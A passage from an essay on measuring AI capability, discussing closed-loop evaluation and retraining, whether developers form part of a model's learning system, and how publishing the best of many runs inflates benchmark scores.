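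Agreement also can't determine what counts as success. Even if every member of the chess club independently found WorstFish excellent, they would have confirmed only that it is good at reversed chess.

### Measurers who train and select

Developers often measure an AI system in order to change it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a procedure for doing so. The paper defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer may cause it to fail a single item. When a model is consistently weak on a group, the developers choose new training data based on that weakness.

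Such a measurer affects what the model can do, unlike the researcher counting Otto's arrivals. But someone can help produce an ability without being part of whatever has it. A piano teacher listens for mistakes and sets exercises to correct them, and years later the pupil plays without the teacher. A trained model likewise keeps its skill if the people who tested it leave the company.

There is a better case for including the measurer in the system that *learns*. If a model improves only when its developers study its failures and retrain it, the model alone lacks the ability to improve in that way. The developers find the weaknesses and choose the remedies, so they belong to the learning system much as the ship's plotter belongs to the navigation team. A model that could find and correct its own weaknesses would have more of that ability itself. This matters for definitions such as Chollet's,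 which equate intelligence with efficient learning, because the learner may be the model and its developers together.

Choosing which result to publish can raise a model's score without changing its ability. Suppose a developer makes twenty versions of a model, each with a 60 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. The developer gives them all the same hundred-question test and publishes the best result. If their errors are independent, the winning version will score about 69 on average. The extra nine points come from picking the luckiest of twenty results, and the winning version would score 60 on average on a fresh set of a hundred questions.
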